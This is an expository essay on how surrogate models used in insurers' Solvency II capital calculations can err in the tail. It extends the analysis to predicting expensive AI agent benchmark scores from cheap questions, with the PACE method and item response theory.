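With one risk, a given loss usually comes from one scenario. If the one-in-200 event is a 40% fall in share prices and the surrogate is 10% too low there, the capital requirement will also be 10% too low. With several risks, many combinations produce the same loss. A severe fall in share prices might cost the company as much as a mild fall combined with lower interest rates. Hursey and colleagues call the set of all such combinations the *curve of constant loss*. A surrogate may be too high along some parts of this curve and too low along others.

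Suppose we count the scenarios with losses above €100 million, using a surrogate that is €10 million too high in half of all scenarios and €10 million too low in the other half. Half of the scenarios with true losses between €90 and €100 million will be wrongly counted, and half of those between €100 and €110 million will be missed. If the two bands contain equally many scenarios, the count will be correct, even though it includes some of the wrong scenarios.

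When the errors are small, this leads to a simple approximation:

surrogate's quantile − true quantile ≈ average of (surrogate's loss − true loss) over the scenarios whose true loss equals the quantile.

Large errors do no harm if the positive and negative ones cancel out in the average. Errors far from this curve hardly matter.

The errors don't cancel completely. A tail has more scenarios just below the threshold than just above it, so errors move more scenarios up across the threshold than down. The noise in Gordy and Juneja's inner runs raised the quantile for the same reason. If the losses and errors are independent and normally distributed, errors with a tenth of the losses' standard deviation raise the one-in-200 loss, measured from the mean, by 0.5%. Errors three times that size raise it by 4.4%.

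If a formula fitted by least squares includes a constant term, its errors average exactly zero over the fitting set. But Hursey and colleagues point out that a least-squares fit does not guarantee that the errors average zero on the particular curve that determines the capital requirement.

Errors could cancel in the same way when estimating an AI model's failure rate across millions of uses. But deciding whether a new model has a dangerous capability requires the right answer for that particular model, and errors on other models cannot compensate for a wrong one.

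### When they do not cancel

Cancellation fails if one risk dominates, because the curve of constant loss then shrinks to nearly a single point. In Hursey and colleagues' example, interest rates came closest to causing this problem. Their full model put a floor under interest rates, so the cost of the guarantee flattened out at low rates, and a quadratic could not fit the bend. They accepted the quadratic because its error stayed below £5 million until yields had fallen by 2.5 percentage points, which was more than the one-in-200 fall of about 2 points.

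That margin can disappear without any change to the surrogate. If yields fall by one point and the company keeps using the old fit, a further fall of 1.5 points will take them past the limit. At the volatility assumed in the study, a fall at least that large happens about one year in 44. The region where the surrogate breaks down would then include the one-in-200 event.

A surrogate's errors may also all have the same sign. *Consideration of the proxy modelling validation framework* (2024), by a working party of British actuaries, gives an example using annuities, which pay customers an income for life. An early polynomial fit overstated the full model's result in every interest-rate scenario, by about £640 million on average. Subtracting £640 million from every result would have corrected the average but left large errors in individual scenarios. Adding higher-order terms removed the bias.

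Adding fitting runs reduces scenario errors much more reliably than distribution errors. Hursey and colleagues fitted the same 63-term polynomial to different numbers of scenarios and tested each version on the same 4,500 other scenarios. They also tried radial basis functions, which, much like kriging, predict a scenario's result from its distance to the fitted scenarios.

| Surrogate | Fitting runs | Range of scenario errors | Root mean square error | Error at 99.5th percentile |
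|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, random scenarios | 100 | −53.3% to +38.3% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Polynomial, random scenarios | 200 | −19.4% to +102.7% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Polynomial, random scenarios | 400 | −7.8% to +14.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Polynomial, random scenarios | 1,000 | −7.5% to +5.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Polynomial, scenarios chosen by formula | 63 | −7.2% to +4.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Radial basis functions | 100 | −2.1% to +3.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
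| Radial basis functions | 400 | −0.9% to +1.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Using ten times as many random scenarios cut the polynomial's typical error by more than two-thirds but reduced its quantile error only from 1.1% to 0.7%. Doubling the number of random scenarios from 100 to 200 made its worst overestimate much larger. The 63 scenarios chosen by formula did about as well as 400 to 500 random ones on most measures, so the choice of scenarios can matter more than their number. With 100 runs, radial basis functions had about a third of the polynomial's quantile error.

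The 100-run polynomial's error was 1.1%, compared with less than 0.2% in the test with 20,000 scenarios. Much of the difference is due to the number of test scenarios. Only about 22 of 4,500 scenarios lie beyond the 99.5th percentile, against 100 of 20,000, so fewer errors can cancel out. At the 99.9th percentile, which only four or five scenarios exceed, the error was 1.7%.

But chance may not be the whole explanation. All the polynomial fits, including some that the table leaves out, underestimated the 99.5th percentile. They shared a formula and a set of test scenarios, so they are not independent results, but the formula may give values that are slightly too low in that region. For the version with 63 chosen scenarios, Hursey and colleagues estimate that an error of around 0.5% remained even with 20,000 test scenarios.

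In the annuity example, the working party compared five ways of fitting a polynomial, using about 10,000 test scenarios. For all five, the largest error was roughly 10 to 16 times the typical (root mean square) error. Lasso regression did best, with a typical error of £25 million and a largest error of £248 million. Exact interpolation did worst, with £60 million and £960 million. If the errors had followed a normal distribution, the largest of 10,000 would have been about four times the typical one. A company that checked only the typical error would therefore not have known how large the worst errors were.

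Interactions between risks probably explain part of the difference between the methods. The interpolated polynomial had terms combining at most three risks, which the working party had expected to be enough. When the working party let an algorithm choose the terms, about a tenth of them combined four risks. The "full model" was again simplified, and the working party does not expect real surrogates to fit as well.

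It also tested least-squares Monte Carlo on a fund with a guarantee. The root mean square error was £18 million and the largest error was £68 million, which was significant compared with the cost of the guarantee. In some scenarios the fitted polynomial gave the guarantee a negative cost, which is impossible.

### Why checking one scenario misleads

An insurer that needs a surrogate can't compute the true quantile, so it can't measure the distribution error directly. An obvious check is to run the full model on the *biting scenario*, which is the actuarial term for the scenario that the surrogate places at the 99.5th percentile.

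Hursey and colleagues show how checking a surrogate against the full model at a single scenario can mislead. For the biting scenario, their surrogate gave £441.5 million and the full model gave £448.3 million. A company comparing the two would conclude that its capital figure was £6.8 million too low. The figure was actually only £0.7 million too low, so raising it by £6.8 million would make it £6.1 million too high. Refitting the surrogate to match that scenario would be worse still, because it could upset the balance of errors elsewhere on the curve. The check correctly measures the scenario error at one point, but the company needs the average error along the whole curve.

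They recommend testing a range of scenarios along the curve instead. Murphy and Radun report in *Uncertain terms*, an article in the magazine *The Actuary*, that the average error over scenarios around the 99.5th percentile is a "surprisingly good estimate" of the effect on capital, even when the errors get quite big. The approximation above implies the same. If the errors near the quantile have a standard deviation of £5 million, the average of 25 chosen at random will typically be within about £1 million of the true average.

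Some insurers average the scenarios instead of the errors. They take, say, the 500 scenarios around the 99.5th percentile, average the change in each risk, and run the one resulting scenario through the full model. This gives a steadier result from one reporting date to the next, according to the working party's paper. But the surrogate's error in that one scenario can differ from its average error over the 500.

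### What supervisors expect

The Solvency II rules on internal models, which insurers build to calculate their own capital requirements, are fairly general. *Simulation-based capital models* (Androschuck, Gibbs and colleagues, 2017) summarises the relevant ones. Where practicable, a company must derive its capital requirement directly from its model's distribution of outcomes, and the model must undergo independent validation. Guidelines from EIOPA, the European Union's insurance authority, add that the distribution should capture all the relevant characteristics of the company's risks and that estimates of quantiles for bad outcomes should remain reliable. The surrogate is part of the internal model, so these standards apply to it too, but insurers set their own limits for its error.

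The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has gone into more detail. It surveyed eleven firms in 2018, and *Proxy Modelling Survey* (Malik, 2019) describes the best practice it saw. These practices were not binding, and no firm followed best practice in every area. The PRA said at the time that it was considering consulting on formal expectations for surrogates. It later published a general statement on internal models, including their validation, which took effect on 31 December 2024 (PRA, 2024).

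All eleven firms compared the surrogate with the full model in scenarios they had not used for fitting. Several ran hundreds of these tests at each reporting date, and one ran more than 1,000. Even 1,000 tests are few when there are many risks. Testing every combination of three levels of nine risks would take 19,683 runs, and each further risk would triple the number. In *Observations from recent regulatory reviews* (2019), a letter to chief actuaries, Malik concludes that firms could not produce enough test results for a purely statistical validation. The best firms mixed random and systematic scenarios with some chosen by experts.

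The PRA also preferred firms to judge each error against the full model's loss in that scenario. Many instead set their error limit as a fixed sum or a percentage of the capital requirement. The percentage is circular, because the surrogate calculates the requirement, and either limit can be too lenient for small losses. An error of £5 million may be acceptable on a loss of £450 million but not on one of £20 million.

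For summary statistics, Malik favours measures such as the mean absolute error, in which positive and negative errors cannot offset each other. In the approximation above, the quantile is accurate because errors do offset, so a signed average near the 99.5th percentile estimates the error in today's capital requirement. An absolute average is useful alongside it because it can reveal that the requirement may be right only because large errors happen to balance, which may no longer be true next quarter.

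The PRA also cares about individual scenarios because it regards ranking them as the surrogate's main purpose. Insurers use the ranking to decide which risks to reduce and how much capital to allocate to each part of the business. A surrogate with the right 99.5th percentile may still attribute it to a fall in share prices when the real threat is people living longer. Malik therefore recommends testing whether the surrogate and the full model rank scenarios in the same order. In the working party's example of such a test, the surrogate's 99.5th-percentile scenario was only at about the 99.25th percentile of the full model, a one-in-133 event instead of a one-in-200 one.

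When tests revealed an error near the capital requirement, the best firms in the survey adjusted the requirement only upwards. The working party says the PRA does not permit reductions. Adjusting only upwards makes a company less likely to hold too little capital, but it also means that chance errors in the tests can only raise the requirement. The more accurately a company estimates the average error, the less extra capital it has to hold as a result.

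### The shocks of 2020 and 2022

A brief search found no documented case of an insurer's surrogate failing in the market shocks of 2020 or 2022. This is weak evidence that none failed, since an insurer could find and correct a failure without publishing it.

The shocks could have caused trouble because many insurers do not refit their surrogates at each reporting date. Instead, they adjust an older fit for changes in markets and in their business, which actuaries call rolling it forward. Malik warns that this can be a significant source of error, especially over long periods. The working party adds that the method may fail in a crash, and recommends that insurers set limits in advance, for instance on movements in the ten-year swap rate, beyond which they must refit.

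The working party also reports that interest rates moved further in 2022 than many firms had assumed for a one-in-200 event. The error was in the probabilities that insurers supply to the surrogate, so even a perfect surrogate would have given the wrong capital requirement. A movement that large could also fall near or beyond the edge of a surrogate's fitted range.

After a shock, an insurer can value its liabilities with the full model and compare the result with the surrogate's value for the same market conditions. Even if the shock is well documented, this comparison measures the scenario error in the one scenario that happened, not the error in the 99.5th percentile, which depends on all the other bad years that might have happened.

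## Why can a surrogate be right on average and wrong about rare events?

A surrogate's average error limits how wrong its tail can be, but the limit is loose. The inequality that Filipović, in work with Cambou, gives for expected shortfall applies to any tail, not only the worst 1% of years:

|surrogate's expected shortfall − true expected shortfall| ≤ ε/p,

where ε is the mean absolute error over all scenarios and p is the tail probability. The average error can therefore grow 200-fold at one in 200 and a million-fold at one in a million.

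The proof starts with the scenarios that make up the true worst fraction p. At worst, all of the surrogate's error falls in these scenarios, which makes its average error there ε/p. So the surrogate's average loss in them is at most ε/p below the true expected shortfall. The surrogate's own expected shortfall is at least as high as that average, because it is taken over the fraction p of scenarios where the surrogate's predicted losses are highest. Swapping the surrogate and the truth gives the limit in the other direction.

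Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, show that the error can reach this limit. They sort the losses of two distributions, compare losses of the same rank, and find the highest expected shortfall possible for a given average difference ε. This maximum is exactly ε/p above the original expected shortfall, so no multiplier smaller than 1/p would be safe. The error reaches the limit if the two distributions differ only in the worst fraction p and all the differences there are in the same direction.

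Sorting the losses also removes some of the error, because errors that only swap losses between scenarios don't affect expected shortfall. If the surrogate gives losses of 90 and 100 in two scenarios where the true losses are 100 and 90, it is off by 10 in each, but the sorted lists are identical.

People who build surrogates more often report the root mean square error, for which the multiplier is 1/√p, or about 14 at one in 200 and 1,000 at one in a million. The 100-run polynomial that Hursey and colleagues tested had a root mean square error of £4.6 million, so its expected shortfall at one in 200 could have been wrong by up to £65 million. They measured an error of £5.0 million at the 99.5th percentile, which is a slightly different quantity from expected shortfall. This limit is for the worst case, and a surrogate whose errors are scattered over all scenarios will usually do much better.

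### From replication error to capital

For a replicating portfolio, Filipović connects this limit to the quality of the fit. Let δ be the root mean square difference between the final value of the liabilities and that of the portfolio, over all possible futures. At the end of the first year, the company values both by averaging over the futures that are still possible. Some of the differences cancel, and the mean absolute error in the one-year loss is at most Cδ. The constant C allows for the gap between risk-neutral and real-world probabilities. It equals 1 if they are the same and grows as they diverge. Dividing by p gives

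error in expected shortfall ≤ Cδ/p.

The Swiss Solvency Test sets capital by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, so this limit applies directly to it.

Natolski and Werner prove limits on the error that hold for a finite number of instruments in *Mathematical Foundation of the Replicating Portfolio Approach*. They cover both cash-flow matching and terminal-value matching, and they too show how the error affects the capital figure.

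These results are hard to use because δ is an average over every possible future, while the company knows the differences only in the futures it has simulated. Terminal-value matching can therefore have the tighter limit and still do worse on new scenarios, as Natolski and Werner report. Simulating more futures is not always the best way to reduce δ. In Filipović's numerical examples, the error from having too few instruments always exceeded the error from simulating too few futures.

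### Value at risk and gaps between losses

A surrogate's error in value at risk can be arbitrarily many times larger than its average error. Suppose a disaster costs €1,000 million and every other scenario costs nothing. The true probability of disaster is 0.51%, but the surrogate misses a few of the disasters and puts it at 0.49%. Its mean absolute error is only €0.2 million. Yet the true one-in-200 (0.5%) value at risk is €1,000 million, and the surrogate puts it at zero. Expected shortfall at the same level differs much less, at €1,000 million in truth and €980 million according to the surrogate.

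The error in value at risk depends on how densely other losses lie around it. Let f be the density of losses near the quantile, so that a narrow range of width d contains a share fd of all scenarios. To raise the value at risk by d, errors have to lift all the losses in that range to its upper end, an average rise of d/2. The average error this takes is ε = fd²/2, which means that an average error of ε can raise the value at risk by about

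√(2ε/f).

The largest possible error in the surrogate's estimate of a quantile is greater when fewer losses lie near that quantile. It also shrinks slowly as the surrogate improves, since making the average error 100 times smaller reduces the largest possible quantile error only tenfold.

Liu and colleagues give an exact formula that also works when the density varies. For normally distributed losses with a standard deviation of 100, it implies that an average error of 0.1 could raise the one-in-200 value at risk by about 45. The same error could raise the expected shortfall by at most 20.

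### A good fit that leaves out the worst event

R-squared, a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the true results that a surrogate accounts for. A perfect surrogate scores 1, but a surrogate can score 0.99 and still be badly wrong about rare, extreme cases.

Suppose ordinary losses are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, and an independent event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 1,000 to the loss. The surrogate predicts ordinary losses exactly but leaves out the event. This omission produces a mean squared error of 1,000²/10,000, or 100. Ordinary losses have a variance of 10,000, and the event raises the total to about 10,100. The surrogate's R-squared is therefore 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.99, and its mean absolute error is 0.1.

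A test on 1,000 random scenarios has a 90% chance of missing the event, and R-squared is then exactly 1. If the event appears once, R-squared is about 0.91, so the tester will almost never see the correct figure of 0.99.

| Tail | Value at risk: surrogate | Value at risk: true | Expected shortfall: surrogate | Expected shortfall: true | Largest error that ε/p allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 258 | 258 | 289 | 304 | 20 |
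| 1 in 1,000 | 309 | 312 | 337 | 406 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 372 | 589 | 396 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 426 | 1,128 | 448 | 1,175 | 10,000 |

An insurer that held capital against the one-in-200 value at risk would hardly notice the omission. At the one-in-10,000 level, the surrogate's expected shortfall is about 396 and the true one is about 1,000. The error of 604 is below the limit of 1,000 because the surrogate's worst 1 in 10,000 scenarios are ordinary bad ones. If the event happened only in those same scenarios, the true figure would be 1,396 and the error would reach the limit.

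The example also has a gap between the ordinary losses and the event, and the true value at risk rises quickly within that gap, from 424 at the one-in-9,000 level to 589 at one in 10,000 and 866 at one in 11,000. Over the same range, the true expected shortfall rises only from 945 to 1,018.

R-squared gets no worse if the event is 100 times rarer and ten times as severe. The true expected shortfall at the one-in-a-million level would then be about 10,000, while the surrogate's would be about 495.

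Such an event is a *missed mode*, a distinct kind of failure too rare to appear in the fitting set. Filipović's figures for a life insurer show how one could arise. With a million identical customers, a death rate of 1% and a payout of 50,000 each, expected claims are 500 million. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is only 5 million. A pandemic that raised the death rate from 1% to 1.1% would add 50 million, which is ten standard deviations, as in the example.

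If the insurer has thought of pandemics, it can add one to its scenarios and run the full model. Otherwise, it would need about 30,000 random scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing even one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, assuming the full model can produce the event. Kriging's margin of error may not reveal the risk either, because an event that is independent of interest rates and share prices can happen in a year when both are average, close to the scenarios kriging was fitted to. Forecasts of rare AI failures from small tests have the same problem.

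### Fits that favour the centre

Tail errors can also occur in scenarios the analyst included. Least squares weights every scenario equally, so the worst 0.5% have little influence on the fit unless their errors are very large.

A surrogate that is off by 1 in every scenario has a mean squared error of 1. One that is off by 0.5 in 99.5% of scenarios and by 10 in the worst 0.5% has a mean squared error of about 0.75. Least squares would therefore select the second, although its error in the tail is ten times as large. Fitting to a million runs wouldn't change this, because the tail would still make up 0.5% of them. To reduce the tail error, the analyst would have to give tail scenarios more weight, include more of them than would occur at random, or add basis functions that fit both regions.

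### Outside the fitted range

Random fitting sets do not reach far into the tail. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 draws it is about 3.9, so a hundred times as many runs extend the range by only about half. A scenario that combines several risks can also lie outside the fitting set even when each risk is within its own range. For example, an insurer may have fitted its surrogate to large falls in share prices and to large falls in interest rates, but never to both at once.

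In these regions, the term with the highest power largely determines a polynomial's value. Doubling the distance multiplies a squared term by four and a fourth-power term by sixteen. This growth is how the fourth-degree polynomial fitted to the guarantee earlier reached a payout of minus €840.

When kriging has little data near a scenario, it relies on the average or trend the user assumed, so it may predict much the same loss for an extreme scenario as for an ordinary one.

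How a neural network behaves outside the range of its training data depends on what its nodes compute. ReLU networks, the type that Fernandez-Arjona used, continue in a straight line almost immediately outside that range, according to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020). *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) shows that a network that also multiplies quantities together can follow a polynomial instead. The network's design limits the polynomial's degree.

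Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three small networks on the function x² between −3 and 3. All three fitted it almost exactly within that range. Outside it, the ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had at the edge, predicting about 6x − 9. The network with sigmoid nodes, which level off for large inputs, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in language models. It stayed closest to x² just outside the training range but became a straight line further out. At x = 200, it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

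The best choice depends on the function, as a comparison with the earlier guarantee of €100 shows.

| Surrogate | x², fitted from −3 to 3, predicted at 6 | Guarantee, fitted from 80 to 120, predicted at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 36 | 60 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 36 | 109 |
| ReLU network | about 27 | about 60, if it finds the kink |
| Kriging that returns to the average of the fitted range | about 3 | about 6 |

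Rocha and colleagues draw two conditions from cases like these. The surrogate must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must distinguish that function from the others the surrogate can represent. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the data contain only three, it cannot place the other 47. Likewise, a network that has learned one guarantee will not predict a second that takes effect in a deeper crash.

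They go further and argue that a model generalises outside its training data only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This seems too strict for practical purposes. The straight line 6x − 9 differs from x² by (x − 3)², so its error is less than 1% at x = 3.3, which is 10% beyond the data, and 25% at x = 6. If the function is smooth, a surrogate can be useful slightly outside its range, but the risk of a large error grows with distance from the data.

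Some larger networks don't extrapolate in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who found on eight data sets that the predictions of networks with many inputs tended towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best single guess for the training data. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous, because a plausible middling prediction arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. In a safety test, such a prediction would also tend to be too low for extreme cases.

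### Thresholds and kinks

Engineers often use surrogates to estimate how likely a system is to fail. They define a function g of the uncertain inputs that is negative when the system fails, fit a surrogate to g, and count how often the surrogate is negative. *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) shows that this estimate can be wrong no matter how accurate the surrogate is.

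In one simple counterexample, the system fails when g is negative, but g is zero everywhere, so it never fails. The surrogate is −1/N everywhere. As N grows, the surrogate's largest error shrinks towards zero, but its value stays negative in every scenario. It therefore gives a failure probability of 1 for every N, when the true probability is 0.

In their other counterexample, g has a jump. The input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and g is −1 when the input is negative and 0 when it is positive, so the true failure probability is one half. They approximate g by polynomials of increasing degree. The mean squared error goes to zero, but the polynomials keep oscillating around the correct value, an effect known as Gibbs oscillation. Where g is −1, the polynomial stays negative, so the oscillation doesn't affect the estimate. Where g is 0, the polynomial is below zero about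 half the time. The estimated failure probability is therefore about three quarters at any degree.

In both examples, g exactly equals the failure threshold in a large share of scenarios, so an arbitrarily small error can change whether those scenarios count as failures. If failure began at −0.1 instead of zero, the first surrogate would give the right answer for every N of 10 or more, and the polynomials' answer would converge to one half. The examples are therefore artificial, but they show that the accuracy of a surrogate's answer depends on how many scenarios lie close to the threshold. For this reason, Li and Xiu run the original model in the scenarios that the surrogate places near the threshold.

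In the tail, few scenarios lie near the threshold, but failures are also few, and the same small error in the loss causes a larger relative error in the probability of failure. If losses are again normal with a standard deviation of 100, and a surrogate overstates every loss by 10, its estimate of the probability of exceeding the one-in-10 loss is 19% too high. The estimate is 48% too high for the one-in-10,000 loss and 63% too high for the one-in-a-million loss.

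A kink, such as the point where a guarantee takes effect, is easier for polynomials to approximate than a jump. They still converge, but Li and Xiu note that convergence is faster the smoother the function is. The errors tend to be largest around the kink. An insurer's guarantees often take effect just as losses become serious, so these errors may lie close to the scenarios that determine its capital.

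### When the tail comes out right

For a fixed tail probability, a surrogate's expected shortfall converges to the true one whenever its mean absolute error goes to zero. For value at risk to converge, the quantile must also be unique, as Filipović states, meaning that no gap in the losses begins exactly at the chosen probability level. The surrogate's failure probability also converges if the true output has zero probability of falling exactly on the failure threshold. Both of Li and Xiu's counterexamples violate this condition.

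These conditions are mild, but they only cover a surrogate that keeps improving. With a fixed budget, the surrogate's error has to be small relative to the tail probability. For example, to guarantee that an estimate of the one-in-a-million expected shortfall is within 10 of the true value, the mean absolute error would have to be 0.00001 or less.

*Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) gives conditions closer to what an engineer could check. It shows that the error in a failure probability is limited if the approximation's error stays below a known bound in every scenario and the failure region is convex, meaning that any scenario between two failing ones also fails. The bound can instead hold only within a limited region, but the probability of landing outside that region should be much smaller than the failure probability. For a one-in-a-million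 failure, the surrogate's error therefore has to stay below the bound in all but far fewer than a millionth of cases. A system with two separate ways of failing usually doesn't meet the convexity condition.

Random testing can establish such reliability only with a very large number of tests. Suppose a surrogate is exactly right in n random tests, and no error can be larger than M. At 95% confidence, it could still be wrong in up to about 3/n of all scenarios. Its mean absolute error could then be as large as 3M/n, and its error in expected shortfall, the average over the worst fraction p of scenarios, as large as 3M/(np). Since no error can exceed M anyway, the tests don't lower this second limit below M until n is greater than 3/p. That is 600 tests for the worst one in 200 scenarios and 3 million for the worst one in a million. Lowering the limit to a tenth of M takes ten times as many.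 Anyone who could run the full evaluation that many times could measure the tail directly, without a surrogate. With fewer runs, confidence in the tail has to come from other sources, such as the terms of an insurance contract or tests that the analyst deliberately places in the tail.

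## Can cheap tests predict the result of an expensive AI evaluation?

An evaluator predicting one new AI model's result on an expensive test can't rely on errors canceling out, as they may for an insurer's surrogate. Here, each "scenario" is an AI model, and the fitting set consists of older models that have results from both the cheap test and the expensive one. Few models have results from the most expensive tests, so these fitting sets tend to be small.

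PACE, a surrogate that Song and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a model's answers to about 100 questions that are cheap to run to predict the model's score on a benchmark of agent tasks.

### How PACE chooses its questions

Song and colleagues collected leaderboard scores on four agent benchmarks for 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. They also collected the models' results on 44,238 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks of skills such as planning, mathematics, coding and reading images. They then built a surrogate for each agent benchmark in four steps.

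1. They calculate the *relevance* of every question, which is the rank correlation between the models' results on it and their agent scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. Relevance ignores the sign.
2. They calculate each question's *leverage*. A singular value decomposition summarises the whole table of results as a few underlying patterns, and a question has high leverage if it contributes a lot to them.
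3. They select one group of questions by relevance alone and another by relevance multiplied by leverage, making sure that the two groups together contain 100 different questions.
4. They fit a linear regression to each group and take a weighted average of the two predictions.

Suppose four models have agent scores of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. A question that only the best two answer correctly has a relevance of 0.89, while one that only the best and the worst answer correctly has a relevance of zero. A question that all four answer correctly doesn't help because it doesn't distinguish between them.

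Song and colleagues have too few models to estimate 100 separate weights, so they compress the answers into a few patterns before fitting and penalise large weights.

To test the method, they select the questions and fit the weights using 13 of the 14 models, then predict the score of the model they left out. They repeat this for each model.

### Accuracy and cost

| Agent benchmark | Task | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
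|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answering questions with web browsing and other tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs reported with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that expose a bug | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest mean error, two points, but also the lowest rank correlation. The error is probably small because the 14 models' scores were close together, so even a poor prediction could not miss by much. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.61, so the predictions account for only about 37% of the variation between models.

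Song and colleagues give no error bars for these results. With 14 models, a conventional 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.67 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The reported errors may also be slightly too low if the researchers tuned the method's settings, such as the weight given to each group of questions, on the same left-out models they used to measure those errors.

More questions help only a little. The average error was 4.0 points with 25 questions, 3.3 with 400 and 3.4 with 500. The small number of models probably limits the accuracy more than the number of questions does.

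The agent scores that PACE tries to predict are noisy. GAIA has 165 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.9 points. Song and colleagues allow for this by resampling each benchmark's tasks 300 times and fitting the regression to all the resulting scores. Without this step, the average error rises from 3.8 to 4.6 points and the rank correlation falls from 0.81 to 0.66. The gain is slightly puzzling, because repeating each model's answers 300 times with slightly different scores should barely change an ordinary least-squares fit, which depends only on the average of those scores. But the repetition also makes the penalty on large weights relatively weaker, which may be why the predictions improve.

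The cost savings are less doubtful. Most of the cheap questions cost between 0.4 and 2 cents each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 100 of them cost a dollar or two. At the prices Song and colleagues give, the full SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, GAIA about $63 and all four benchmarks about $1,270. They put PACE's cost at well under 1% of the full evaluation. They also find that reaching the same accuracy by running a random sample of the agent tasks costs about 100 times as much as PACE.

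These figures leave out the cost of the fitting set. If every model cost as much to run as Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing 14 of them on all the agent tasks and cheap benchmarks would cost up to about $30,000. A team that paid for all of this itself would need to replace about 24 full evaluations with PACE before it saved any money. It would also have to pay again whenever it refreshed the fitting set, which Song and colleagues recommend doing periodically as models change.

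### A portfolio of questions

PACE closely resembles a replicating portfolio, with questions in place of bonds and options. A regression on a few expensive results in effect sets the weight of each question so that the weighted total matches the agent scores of the models already tested.

Both methods require choosing a few components from thousands of candidates. Song and colleagues also tried selecting and fitting in one step with lasso regression, as Fernandez-Arjona did for instruments. Its average error was 0.5 points on the models it was fitted to, but 5.7 points on the models left out. PACE's error rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 points. The fourth-degree polynomial fitted to the guarantee failed in the same way as lasso.

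We could choose a put option as the alternative to the polynomial because we knew the terms of the guarantee. No contract links a cheap question to an agent task, and some of PACE's choices look odd. Of the 100 questions it selected to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 test image understanding, although that benchmark contains only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the best models most sharply, while most of the models can already do the simpler coding and planning questions. That is plausible, but the surrogate then relies on visual and coding skills continuing to improve together. If a developer improved only how its model reads images, PACE would probably predict that the model had also become a better coding agent.

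Some of the correlations may also be accidental. Even if none of the 44,238 questions were related to agent tasks, roughly 300 of them would show a rank correlation stronger than 0.7 across 13 models by chance. Song and colleagues reselect the questions each time they leave out a model, so their reported errors already include the effect of chance correlations. But an analyst can't tell which of the chosen questions correlate only by chance.

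A developer who knows which 100 questions count could train a model to answer them, so Song and colleagues suggest keeping the set private or changing it regularly. Insurers don't have this problem, because building a surrogate for their liabilities doesn't change those liabilities.

### Shortening a test with item response theory

PACE replaces one test with another. An older approach asks only some of the questions in a test and estimates the score on the rest. It usually relies on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams. In a common version, the probability that a model of ability θ answers question *i* correctly is

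Pᵢ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))).

Here bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If aᵢ is 1, a model two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance, and one two units below has a 12% chance. Other versions add a lower limit for lucky guesses, or an upper limit below 100%.

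An evaluator first estimates a and b for every question from the results of many models. A new model then needs to answer only enough questions to estimate its θ. The evaluator puts that θ into the formula for every question and averages the probabilities to predict the model's score on the whole test.

The evaluator can also choose the questions as the test goes along. The information that a question gives about θ is

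aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ),

which is largest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, such a question is worth 0.25. One that the model has a 98% chance of getting right is worth about 0.02, so it would take about 13 of them to learn as much. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Every model answers the same ten questions, which give a first estimate of its ability. The program then asks whichever remaining question is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. The standard error of θ is approximately one divided by the square root of the total information, so 100 ideal questions with a equal to 1 would bring it down to 0.2.

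Early applications to language models include tinyBenchmarks (2024), which estimated full scores from selected examples, and metabench (2025), which drew on more than 5,000 model records for six benchmarks. Recent methods choose questions adaptively and save more. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites savings of up to 90% of the questions. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to answers with continuous scores, not just right or wrong, and stops testing once the ranking is clear. It used 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than an adaptive test of fixed length. The *Latency-Response Theory Model* also uses the length of a model's written reasoning, and needed fewer questions than item response theory alone to estimate ability accurately.

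"Accurately" here means close to the ability the same method estimates from all the questions. A short test can reproduce the results of a long one very well even if the long one measures nothing relevant to safety. The theory can at least help find bad questions. Land and Bikel use it to identify ambiguous questions and probable errors in answer keys in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026).

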